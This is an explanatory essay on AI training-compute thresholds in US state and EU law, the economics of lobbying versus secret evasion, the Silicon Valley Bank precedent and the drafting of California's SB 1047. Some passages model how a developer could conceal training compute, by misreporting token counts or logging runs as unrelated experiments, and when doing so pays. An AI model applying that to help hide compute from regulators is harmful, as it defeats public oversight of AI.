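# Lobbying to change AI compute thresholds instead of evading them

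## What is a compute threshold, and what can a company do that dislikes one?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on an AI model's developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California sets one at 10^26. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must do things like publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or assess the model for dangerous abilities. Developers of models below the threshold don't have those duties, though other rules may still apply.

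Some developers that don't want the duties that apply above a compute threshold can stay below it, cross it secretly, or try to change the law. Developers and their trade groups have tried to change the law in several American states, in Washington and in Brussels. Whether this is usually cheaper for a large company than secret evasion depends partly on how regulators set the threshold and what rules apply above it.

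### Counting operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. Thresholds count total FLOP, whereas the FLOP/s figures that chip makers quote are operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a widely used chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice, because real training runs fall well short of full speed.

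Before a run begins there are no chip hours to add up. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb instead:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The six has a simple origin. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active ones count.)

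Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the Californian one, so the model can trigger duties under European law but not under Californian law.

The formula covers only the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count this later work. They argued that the known statistical relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. But a recital to the EU's AI Act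 includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data, and California's statute explicitly counts reinforcement learning. The 1% figure is probably too low now, since developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

Heim and Koessler also noted that there was no standard way to measure compute, but they thought the details were not critical while the compute used in large runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a regulator trying to catch the biggest models. But for a company whose next model will land within 10% of the threshold, whether the law applies at all can depend on the counting rules.

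### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test that until the model exists, and even then the tests are hard to run and harder to interpret. Compute, however, can be estimated before training starts. California's definition of who is covered relies on this. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also directs the state's Department of Technology to consider, among other things, whether a company can find out early that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer when the department recommends updates. Compute does well on all three. For instance, firms that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without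 seeing the customer's model.

Lawmakers also wanted to leave small companies alone. Compute costs money roughly in proportion to its quantity, so a high threshold covers developers with large budgets. In its findings, the California legislature wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It apparently did not trust a compute threshold alone to do this, because it reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Heim and Koessler had already pointed out the problem that, as computing gets cheaper, more developers with modest budgets cross any fixed threshold.

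Compute remains a crude proxy for danger, as Heim and Koessler concede, because some harmless models will exceed a threshold and some dangerous ones will fall below it. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker also objected that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler's answer was to use the threshold as a first filter for which models regulators should examine, and to base the precautions for each model on closer tests. Better training methods do make this filter less reliable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 at or below 10^26 operations, a figure that includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

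### The thresholds in December 2026

Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act calls such a model a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission, and became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, which can amend parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. It had not committed to doing so as of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

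California's law has two tiers. Any frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above the threshold, must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same compute and revenue thresholds, which will both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

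South Korea's threshold is less certain. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, lists a criterion of 10^26 FLOP alongside two others. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system must meet all three. But a policy tracker entry, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, reports that the signed decree left out the safety provisions that the government had drafted. The table follows Eichen's account, which is more persuasive because he worked through the decree and the ministry's guidelines in detail. The disagreement matters little for now, since the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year.

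| Jurisdiction | Training compute | Second criterion | Main duties above the line | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Above 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes |
| California | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Report on each new model and on incidents; large developers also publish a risk framework | Yes |
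| South Korea | 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology and potential for broad impact on life, safety or rights | Run risk-management and incident-response programs | Probably; fines mostly deferred |
| New York | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure filing with the state | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Above 10^26 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | From 1 January 2027 |

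The three American states use the same compute threshold but impose different requirements. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both allow 72 hours. Illinois will also phase in its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028.

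### Four responses

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20% above California's threshold.

It can comply. It publishes its framework, issues a report when it releases the model, and tells the state if something goes badly wrong.

The company can also avoid the rule lawfully, by openly arranging its affairs so that the rule does not apply. If it cuts the training data to 16 trillion tokens, the run comes to 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That leaves 4 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which California also counts. Training with less compute usually produces a less capable model, and so less of the risk that worried the regulator, which is why Heim and Koessler regard compute as hard to circumvent. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed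 or operated at least partly in the state, so a developer could also avoid it by staying out of New York, but it would lose its customers there.

Covert exit means escaping the rule while appearing to obey it. The company trains on all 20 trillion tokens but claims it used 16 trillion, or it logs the last part of the run as an unrelated experiment.

The company can also use voice, which means openly trying to change the rule. Voice includes lobbying legislators, answering public consultations, spending on elections and suing. A company can easily combine it with the other responses, and may well comply with a law while lobbying against it.

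"Exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked what people do when a firm or organization they depend on gets worse. Customers can leave for a competitor (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. In his best-known example of how exit and voice interact, the Nigerian railways kept giving poor service even though trucks competed with them for freight. The shippers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and the state covered the railways' losses, so management felt neither the complaints nor the lost revenue.

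Exit in Hirschman's sense is visible. The firm sees its customers leave, and the loss can push it to improve. Lawful avoidance is the nearest equivalent here. When a developer publicly keeps a model out of a market, officials notice, and the threat of doing so can strengthen the developer's bargaining position. With covert exit, the regulator sees a company that seems to comply, so it learns nothing about whether the rule is too strict and has no reason to change it. The company can't use its evasion as a bargaining threat either, because mentioning it would reveal it. But unlike Hirschman's departing customer, a secret evader can go on lobbying, because it still sells in the jurisdiction and can still take part in consultations.

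### What a lobbyist can ask for

Lobbyists broadly aim to raise a compute threshold, reshape it or defeat it entirely. Reshaping it means changing what is counted, who is covered or what crossing it triggers. In practice, their requests are more specific and fall under seven targets. The examples here are invented.

- The number: a developer asks the legislature to replace 10^26 with 10^27.
- What is counted: a developer accepts 10^26 on condition that only pre-training counts toward it.
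- A second criterion: a start-up association asks that the law cover only models that also cost more than $200 million to train.
- Exemption or equivalence: a company asks a state to treat it as compliant if it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025 by which model providers can show that they meet the AI Act.
- The duties above the line: a developer leaves the threshold alone and asks to file a yearly summary in place of an outside audit.
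- The level of government: a trade group asks Congress for preemption, meaning a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter.
- Outright repeal: a coalition asks the legislature to strike the threshold and every duty that depends on it.

Adding a second criterion shrinks the group of covered developers if it is joined to the compute threshold by "and", as the revenue line is for California's heavier duties, and enlarges the group if it is joined by "or". A separate Illinois General Assembly bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or cost more than $100 million in compute, so a model above the cost line is covered even if it stays below the compute threshold.

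Real bargaining also includes changes outside this list. The California State Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53 recorded several changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". The legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Removing that power didn't change anyone's duties immediately, but it determined who could later change which developers the law covers, and that may matter more than which ones it covered at first.

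Targets also differ in how long a win lasts. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported for the period since 2010, they will go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. A frontier developer that wins a tenfold increase in the threshold therefore delays its coverage by less than two years. Lighter duties and a federal law that overrides state laws both keep their value however large the models become.

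## When is it cheaper to change a rule than to break it in secret?

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which a firm either bribes an official to ignore a costly rule or lobbies the government to relax it. Their theory is useful here because hiding a training run, like bribery, is secret, leaves the rule in force, and has to continue for as long as the rule lasts.

### Bribing and lobbying

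*Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (Harstad and Svensson, 2011) models a firm that can comply with a rule, bribe the official who enforces it, or lobby the government to relax it. In the model, small firms tend to bribe, and they switch to lobbying if they grow large enough.

Firms switch from bribery to lobbying as they grow because bribes become more expensive. A bribe buys only a temporary exemption, since the official can't credibly promise not to ask for more later. As the firm builds up capital, it has more to lose, so the official can demand more. Economists call this a holdup problem. Lobbying is expensive at the start, but the firm has nothing more to pay once the government relaxes the rule.

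When bribes rise with a firm's capital, lobbying pays for itself sooner for larger firms. Suppose an official demands a yearly bribe of 1% of a firm's capital, and a successful lobbying campaign costs $500,000. A firm with $1 million in capital would pay $10,000 a year in bribes, so lobbying would take 50 years to pay for itself. A firm with $20 million would pay $200,000 a year, so lobbying would pay for itself in two and a half years.

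Some firms never get that far, because they foresee the larger bribes and decide not to invest. According to *Bribes, lobbying and development*, The Journalist's Resource's summary of the paper, tough penalties for corruption make firms more likely to lobby, but they also raise the bribes officials demand, which further discourages investment.

Survey evidence broadly fits the model. Bennedsen, Feldmann and Lassen (2011), in *Lobbying and Bribes*, used a World Bank survey that asked firms how much influence they had over the executive, the legislature, ministries and regulators. Most of their estimates rest on 4,000 to 5,000 firms in 57 countries. About half the firms said they never had any influence. Larger and older firms reported more influence and paid bribes less often. The researchers also tried to separate cause from effect, and found that influence reduced the corruption a firm faced,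 while less corruption didn't bring a firm more influence. They concluded that firms that can help design rules may have less incentive to break them.

That conclusion gives only moderate support to the idea that lobbying replaces secret rule-breaking, because the firms rated their own influence and some of those paying bribes were probably being extorted. In *Lobbying, Corruption and Other Banes*, Campos and Giovannoni use a survey of about 6,000 firms in 26 countries to argue that political institutions shape whether firms lobby or bribe. They also challenge the common view that firms bribe in poor countries and lobby in rich ones.

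*Eight Questions about Corruption* (Svensson, 2005) describes several ways in which lobbying differs from bribery, and most of them also apply when a firm conceals something without bribing anyone. Successful lobbying helps every firm in the sector, including firms that enter later, whereas a bribe mainly helps the firm that pays it and a hidden training run helps only the developer that hides it. Lobbying also tends to have longer-lasting effects, because reinstating an old law takes effort, while a developer has to hide each new run separately. Lobbying often requires firms to cooperate, which concealment doesn't.

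A developer that lies about its training compute has no corrupt official raising the price of a bribe every year, which weakens the model's main reason for large firms to prefer lobbying. That reason still has some force because engineers, accountants and cloud providers may know about the hidden run. None of them can commit to staying silent forever, and the more the company would lose from exposure, the more they could demand for their silence. But unlike a bribed official, a deceived regulator hasn't agreed to look away, so the main question for the developer is how likely the regulator is to find the run.

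### The expected penalty

Economists usually approach that question through the study of crime and tax evasion. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker treated a potential offender as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the punishment, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972. Their taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that the tax office investigates with a fixed probability and charges a penalty rate on whatever he hid. Hiding some income pays on average if:

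chance of detection × penalty rate < tax rate

With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, hiding income pays if the chance of detection is below one half.

A government can deter evasion with frequent inspections and light fines, or with rare inspections and heavy fines. A 10% chance of a $10 million fine and a 1% chance of a $100 million fine both cost an offender $1 million on average. The heavy fine is cheaper for the government because it needs fewer inspectors. But a company can't lose more than it has. Either fine would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million in the bank, so the start-up should fear the 10% chance far more.

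The taxpayer in Allingham and Sandmo's model dislikes risk, so he declares more income than he would if he considered only the average outcome. A large developer whose share price depends on public trust may be cautious in the same way.

### A test for voice and covert exit

These ideas give a simple test of whether lobbying is cheaper than concealment. Suppose a developer plans several training runs above a compute threshold and dislikes the duties that follow. The test needs eight quantities:

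- B is what the rule costs the firm each year, beyond what it would have spent on safety anyway. It includes staff time, audits and any delay to releases.
- T is the number of years for which the rule would otherwise apply to the firm.
- L is the total cost of lobbying.
- p is how much the lobbying adds to the chance that the rule changes.
- n is the number of runs the firm would have to hide.
- e is the cost of hiding each run, for example by keeping false records.
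- q is the chance that the regulator discovers at least one hidden run.
- S is what the firm loses if that happens, including fines, customers, staff and the stricter rules that might follow.

A firm that lobbies spends L whatever happens. If the lobbying fails, which has probability 1 − p, the firm complies and pays BT. So voice costs L + (1 − p)BT on average. A firm that hides its runs spends ne for certain and loses S with probability q, so covert exit costs ne + qS. Voice is cheaper when:

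ne + qS > L + (1 − p)BT

The formula simplifies in several ways. It assumes that a successful campaign removes the whole burden at once, so p has to be smaller for a partial or late victory. It also assumes that the rule wouldn't have changed without the firm's lobbying. And q depends on n, because each hidden run is another chance for someone to notice. If the regulator has an 8.5% chance of discovering any one run, it has about a 30% chance of discovering at least one of four.

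In this invented example, a rule costs a developer $10 million a year and will apply for five years, so BT is $50 million. Lobbying costs $4 million and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of repeal. To evade the rule, the developer would have to hide four runs. Hiding each run would cost $2 million, and exposure would cost $400 million. The table gives the average cost of each option, in millions of dollars, if the chance of discovery is 30% and if it is 5%. The last row is for a developer that lobbies first and hides its runs only if the lobbying fails.

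| Course | 30% chance of discovery | 5% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 50 | 50 |
| Lobby, and comply if that fails | 49 | 49 |
| Hide the runs | 128 | 28 |
| Lobby, and hide the runs if that fails | 119.2 | 29.2 |

At a 30% chance of discovery, complying with the rule while lobbying to change it is $79 million cheaper than hiding the runs. Compliance alone accounts for $78 million of that saving, and lobbying adds only $1 million. Hiding the runs becomes cheaper than lobbying when the chance of discovery falls below about 10%.

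I'd be careful with the claim that lobbying is cheaper than evasion, since it is often true simply because compliance is cheaper than evasion. Lobbying is worthwhile in itself only if pBT is greater than L. In the example, pBT is $5 million and L is $4 million, so lobbying is just about worthwhile.

A firm can also both lobby and evade, which weakens the test further. If lobbying fails, the firm can't recover the L it spent, so it chooses between complying and hiding its runs as it would have if it had never lobbied. In this simple model, the opportunity to lobby therefore prevents evasion only when lobbying succeeds and leaves no rule to evade. The table also shows that at a 5% chance of discovery, a developer that intends to hide its runs shouldn't lobby, because evasion is so cheap that removing the rule isn't worth $4 million.

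Lobbying might also change q. A developer that campaigns loudly against a threshold may raise q by attracting closer inspection, or its friends in government may lower q by protecting it. In their review of the field, *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Richter (2013) mention studies that purport to show lobbying helps firms avoid fraud detection, but they warn that much of the evidence on lobbying's effects does not clearly establish causation.

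Evasion is less attractive to large developers than the formula implies. The formula assumes that hiding runs saves the whole of BT, but a company usually can't hide all of its best models, since it wants to sell them. Under California's law, a large developer with one acknowledged model above the compute threshold must publish a safety framework no matter how many other runs it hides. Hiding another run would save it only the work that the law and its own framework require for that model.

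Competition can make a developer prefer secretly breaking the rule to changing it. Raising the threshold would help its rivals too, while secretly ignoring it lets only that developer skip the evaluations and release its model sooner. When a few months' lead is worth a lot of money, it could be worth more than the developer spends on concealment.

### How well lobbying pays

The hardest quantity to estimate is p. The most quoted evidence on the value of lobbying comes from a tax holiday. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let multinational companies bring foreign profits home once at a tax rate of at most 5.25%, instead of the usual 35%. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) compared the tax savings in companies' audited accounts with their disclosed lobbying spending. The 93 companies they identified as having lobbied for the holiday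 spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $220 for every dollar. A University of Kansas press release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009), gives the example of the drug maker Eli Lilly, which disclosed $8.52 million in lobbying and saved more than $2 billion.

The savings in that study are unusually well documented, but the ratio of savings to lobbying spending doesn't show what the lobbying achieved. The study calculated it after the law had passed, so it left out every campaign for a tax break that failed. Companies with the most money abroad also had both the most to save and the most reason to lobby.

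Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to address the second problem. They measured how much each company's political spending rose in the two years when Congress was considering the act. They needed a factor that would affect a company's lobbying but not how much foreign profit it had to bring home, so they used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the company had historically given most. They reasoned that a company whose closest ally was already conservative needed to spend less on winning support for tax cuts. For the median company, they estimated that an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings.

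This is roughly a seventh of the earlier ratio but still very large. The researchers say they designed their method to give an upper bound. Their study also covers only a law that passed, and it passed in favorable circumstances. The World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and Congress expected to save about $50 billion by repealing it, so companies were in effect competing over how to spend that money. No similar pool of money becomes available when a developer asks a legislature to raise a compute threshold.

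*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) gives better evidence on the odds. Kang collected every energy policy proposed in Congress in 2007 and 2008, except those in spending bills. She counted policies rather than bills because Congress often drops a provision from one bill and passes it in another. Of the 538 policies, 45 became law, and more than 70% never reached the floor of either chamber.

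Lobbying reports show how much a company spent in total but not on each policy. Kang therefore built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend on each policy while anticipating what the others will do. She found that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A single coalition would need to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, even with nobody lobbying against it. Opposing lobbies canceled out about 20% of each other's direct effects.

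In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), Kang put the average return on lobbying at 137–152%. The average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, and 1.2% of $500 million is $6 million, twice the $3 million cost. She adds that lobbying may also influence which policies Congress considers, an effect her estimates don't include.

If $3 million of lobbying raises the chance of changing a compute threshold by 1.2 percentage points, as in Kang's figures, lobbying is better than complying only when BT exceeds about $250 million. I doubt that publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents costs a developer anything close to that. A developer that lobbies anyway must think it has better odds than the energy companies had, or that much more is at stake than the current law's duties, such as stricter ones that might come later.

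The odds of successful lobbying vary a lot, so better odds are quite possible. De Figueiredo and Richter describe a study by de Figueiredo and Silverman of universities that lobbied Congress for grants. Lobbying significantly increased a university's grants if its representative or senator sat on a committee that controlled spending, and otherwise had no detectable effect. It may also be easier to block a rule than to remove one. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports research on the American climate bill of 2009, which never became law. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. If this holds for AI, developers would probably have more success fighting a threshold before a legislature adopts it than after.

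### Free riding and selection

Although lobbying appears to pay well, De Figueiredo and Richter report that only about 10% of publicly traded American companies lobby on their own behalf. One reason is the fixed cost of setting up a lobbying operation. Companies that have paid it tend to continue, and one that lobbied one year has a 92% chance of lobbying the next. Smaller companies mostly rely on trade associations.

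Companies lobby when they expect to succeed, so the average return among those that lobby is probably higher than what other companies would get. A developer with no contacts in a state capital shouldn't expect Eli Lilly's results. Kang's method partly corrects for this by modeling the decision to lobby, but she studied only one industry, which had long experience in Washington.

Free riding is another reason for a company not to lobby. The 2004 tax holiday was open to companies that hadn't lobbied for it, and those companies brought home about $90 billion, or 30% of the money in the study. With a tax cut of nearly 30 percentage points, they saved roughly $27 billion without paying for the campaign. Each company would rather let the others pay, and if they all think this way, nobody lobbies. Evasion doesn't have this problem, because only the company that hides a training run benefits from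 it.

But free riding matters less when few companies are affected and each has a lot at stake. In the tax case, 93 companies lobbied even though hundreds of others stood to benefit. The heavier duties in the American state laws fall on only a small group of developers, each rich enough to pay for a campaign alone if it expects to gain more than it spends. Free riding better explains why a start-up just above a threshold might not lobby. The start-up would pay the same fixed costs for a smaller chance of success, and it has less to lose if a regulator catches it cheating. A large developer that already meets the requirements may not want to lobby either, if the rule burdens its competitors more.

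### The $50 billion line

American banking offers a precedent for lobbying over a numerical threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter supervision on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, urged the government to raise that threshold. He argued that it would "stifle our ability to provide credit to our clients" and that his bank posed no systemic risk (Fortune, 2023). Other bank executives asked for the same change, and the lobbying effort that followed cost half a million dollars, according to Mother Jones (2023).

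The banks had to go to Congress for most of what they wanted. In the record of the 2015 Senate hearing, the lawyer Oliver Ireland explained that the Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for some requirements but not for others, including those on capital and liquidity. The Federal Reserve claimed the power to raise the threshold for the plans that banks make for their own collapse, but had kept it at $50 billion. Mark Olson of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, wanted to tie such thresholds to the size of the economy or the banking industry, arguing that a fixed threshold covers more and more small banks over time. Critics of fixed compute thresholds make much the same point, although training runs grow far faster than banks do.

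In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had just passed $50 billion in assets. By early 2022 it had $220 billion, according to Fortune, which made it the 16th-largest American bank but still left it below the threshold. It failed on 10 March 2023.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure seven weeks later. It blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to control their risks, and then its own supervisors, who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and did too little about the ones they found. It also blamed the 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's decisions in applying it, which had left the bank with lower capital and liquidity requirements. According to the passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure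 but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

The American Action Forum, a think tank, disputed the last part, arguing that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises instead of the 2018 reform. The law firm Davis Polk pointed to a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, which attributed weaker supervision to the lighter rules only during the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve cautioned that its staff had written the review quickly and with hindsight. I think the modest version of the review's claim holds up, since a bank with more capital and cash can survive larger losses and withdrawals, though nobody can know whether the extra would have been enough.

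The case shows how cheap lobbying can be when many firms want the same change. Half a million dollars is very little for a bank with tens of billions in assets. But that spending can't take all the credit for the new threshold, since other banks had also asked for it, and the campaign took about three years to succeed. The change wasn't secure either. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve planned to revisit its rules for all banks with more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023).

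The case also suggests a firm can misjudge B. Silicon Valley Bank treated stricter supervision purely as a cost, but if the Federal Reserve is right, some of that cost would have paid for protection the bank turned out to need. A developer that lobbies against testing its models for dangerous abilities could make the same mistake. The formula also leaves out the harm a failure does to everyone else, so the cheapest course for the firm may be bad for the public.

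The banking case is weak evidence about covert exit. Silicon Valley Bank could have openly stayed below $50 billion by turning away deposits, but it could hardly have hidden the deposits it accepted. American banks report their balance sheets to regulators every quarter, outside auditors check the accounts, and customers know about their own deposits. With q so close to 1, a bank that dislikes an asset threshold has little choice but to comply, stay small or lobby. By contrast, a developer that trains a model on its own chips may hold the only complete record of how much compute it used.

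## What did developers do about the threshold in California's SB 1047?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. While the bill was pending, legislators rewrote its compute threshold three times, and most of the big American AI developers wrote letters about the bill.

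The bill called a model above the threshold a "covered model". The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required a developer to write a safety protocol before training such a model, be able to shut it down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules.

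### How the definition changed

The table gives the main versions of the definition. The dates of the amended texts from June onward come from LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

| Text of 2024 | Which models the bill covered | Who could change the compute numbers | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | The legislature | (early version) |
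| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | The legislature | Start-ups, academics and open-source developers |
| 20 June | The same, plus any covered model that someone fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | A new state regulator, from 2027 | The Assembly's privacy committee |
| 19 August | The same, but fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million | An existing state agency, from 2027 | Open-source developers and critics of the new regulator |

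The March text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with that much compute in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. The compute threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) that it exceeded the compute used to train any existing model, and that without testing nobody could rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation. The bill included the performance clause because training methods kept improving, so a fixed compute threshold might soon miss important models.

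The clause was also vague, and the committee's analysts asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May, Wiener (2024) said he had met people from startups, universities and the open-source community and was considering changes to the definition. At a town hall before the June amendments, he announced that a covered model would have to take more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

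The amended text required that "the cost of that quantity of computing power would exceed one hundred million dollars". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi called this change "The Big Flip" because an "or" had become an "and".

The cost test works like a second compute threshold that moves with the price of computing. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and the two tests coincide. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and that becomes the effective threshold. Start-ups therefore won a threshold that would rise without a vote. Frontier developers gained much less, because their training runs were growing far faster than computing was getting cheaper.

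Losing the performance clause probably mattered more. Most of the 2026 Claude models stayed within 10^26 operations, by Kaplan's account, but are far more capable than anything from 2024. The March text would probably have covered them, while the final text would have missed most of them unless the state lowered the number. (Wiener had agreed in April to delete the words "in 2024", which would have let the bar rise as methods improved, but thezvi's account of the June change suggests they were still in the bill.)

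The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then revisited the number, arguing in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June that 10^26 could turn out to be too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, or one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless at a time when developers were training models a thousand times larger. The committee's amendments required a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to update the compute numbers every year from 2027.

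The Division couldn't change the $100 million cost threshold, though. It could raise the compute threshold, but lowering it might achieve nothing. If it cut the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, a training run of that size would cost only $10 million at the price above and would stay exempt. The committee noticed this problem and left it for a future legislature.

The committee also set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute would become the developer of a new covered model. Below the threshold, the original developer would remain responsible for the modified copy. The previous text had set the threshold at 25% of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the new threshold was slightly higher, at 30%. For one trained with 10^27, it was only 3%, so a fine-tuner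 would become responsible after using much less compute than before.

The committee doubted its own threshold for fine-tuning. According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance implied that fine-tuning could start to change a model's behavior with roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. A fine-tuning threshold high enough to exempt small developers left the original developer responsible for changes it could hardly foresee.

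Wiener's August amendments also added a cost test for fine-tuners. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains that a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would never count as a developer, and that no agency could change this. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments also dropped the planned Division, after complaints about "excessive institutional overhead", and gave its power over the threshold to the Government Operations Agency.

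Under the bill's final text, a covered model from 2027 onward would have been one "trained using a quantity of computing power determined by the Government Operations Agency" that also met the existing $100 million test. If the agency did nothing, the existing thresholds would have stayed in place. A nine-member board would have had to approve any new thresholds. The AI industry and the open-source community would each have had a seat on the board, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

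### What the letters asked for

OpenAI (2024) never mentioned the threshold in its letter to Wiener of 21 August. It argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models, because risks such as biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and push engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing safety protocols for such weapons. But its argument would have applied equally to a bill with a threshold of 10^27, and OpenAI later made the same argument in Washington.

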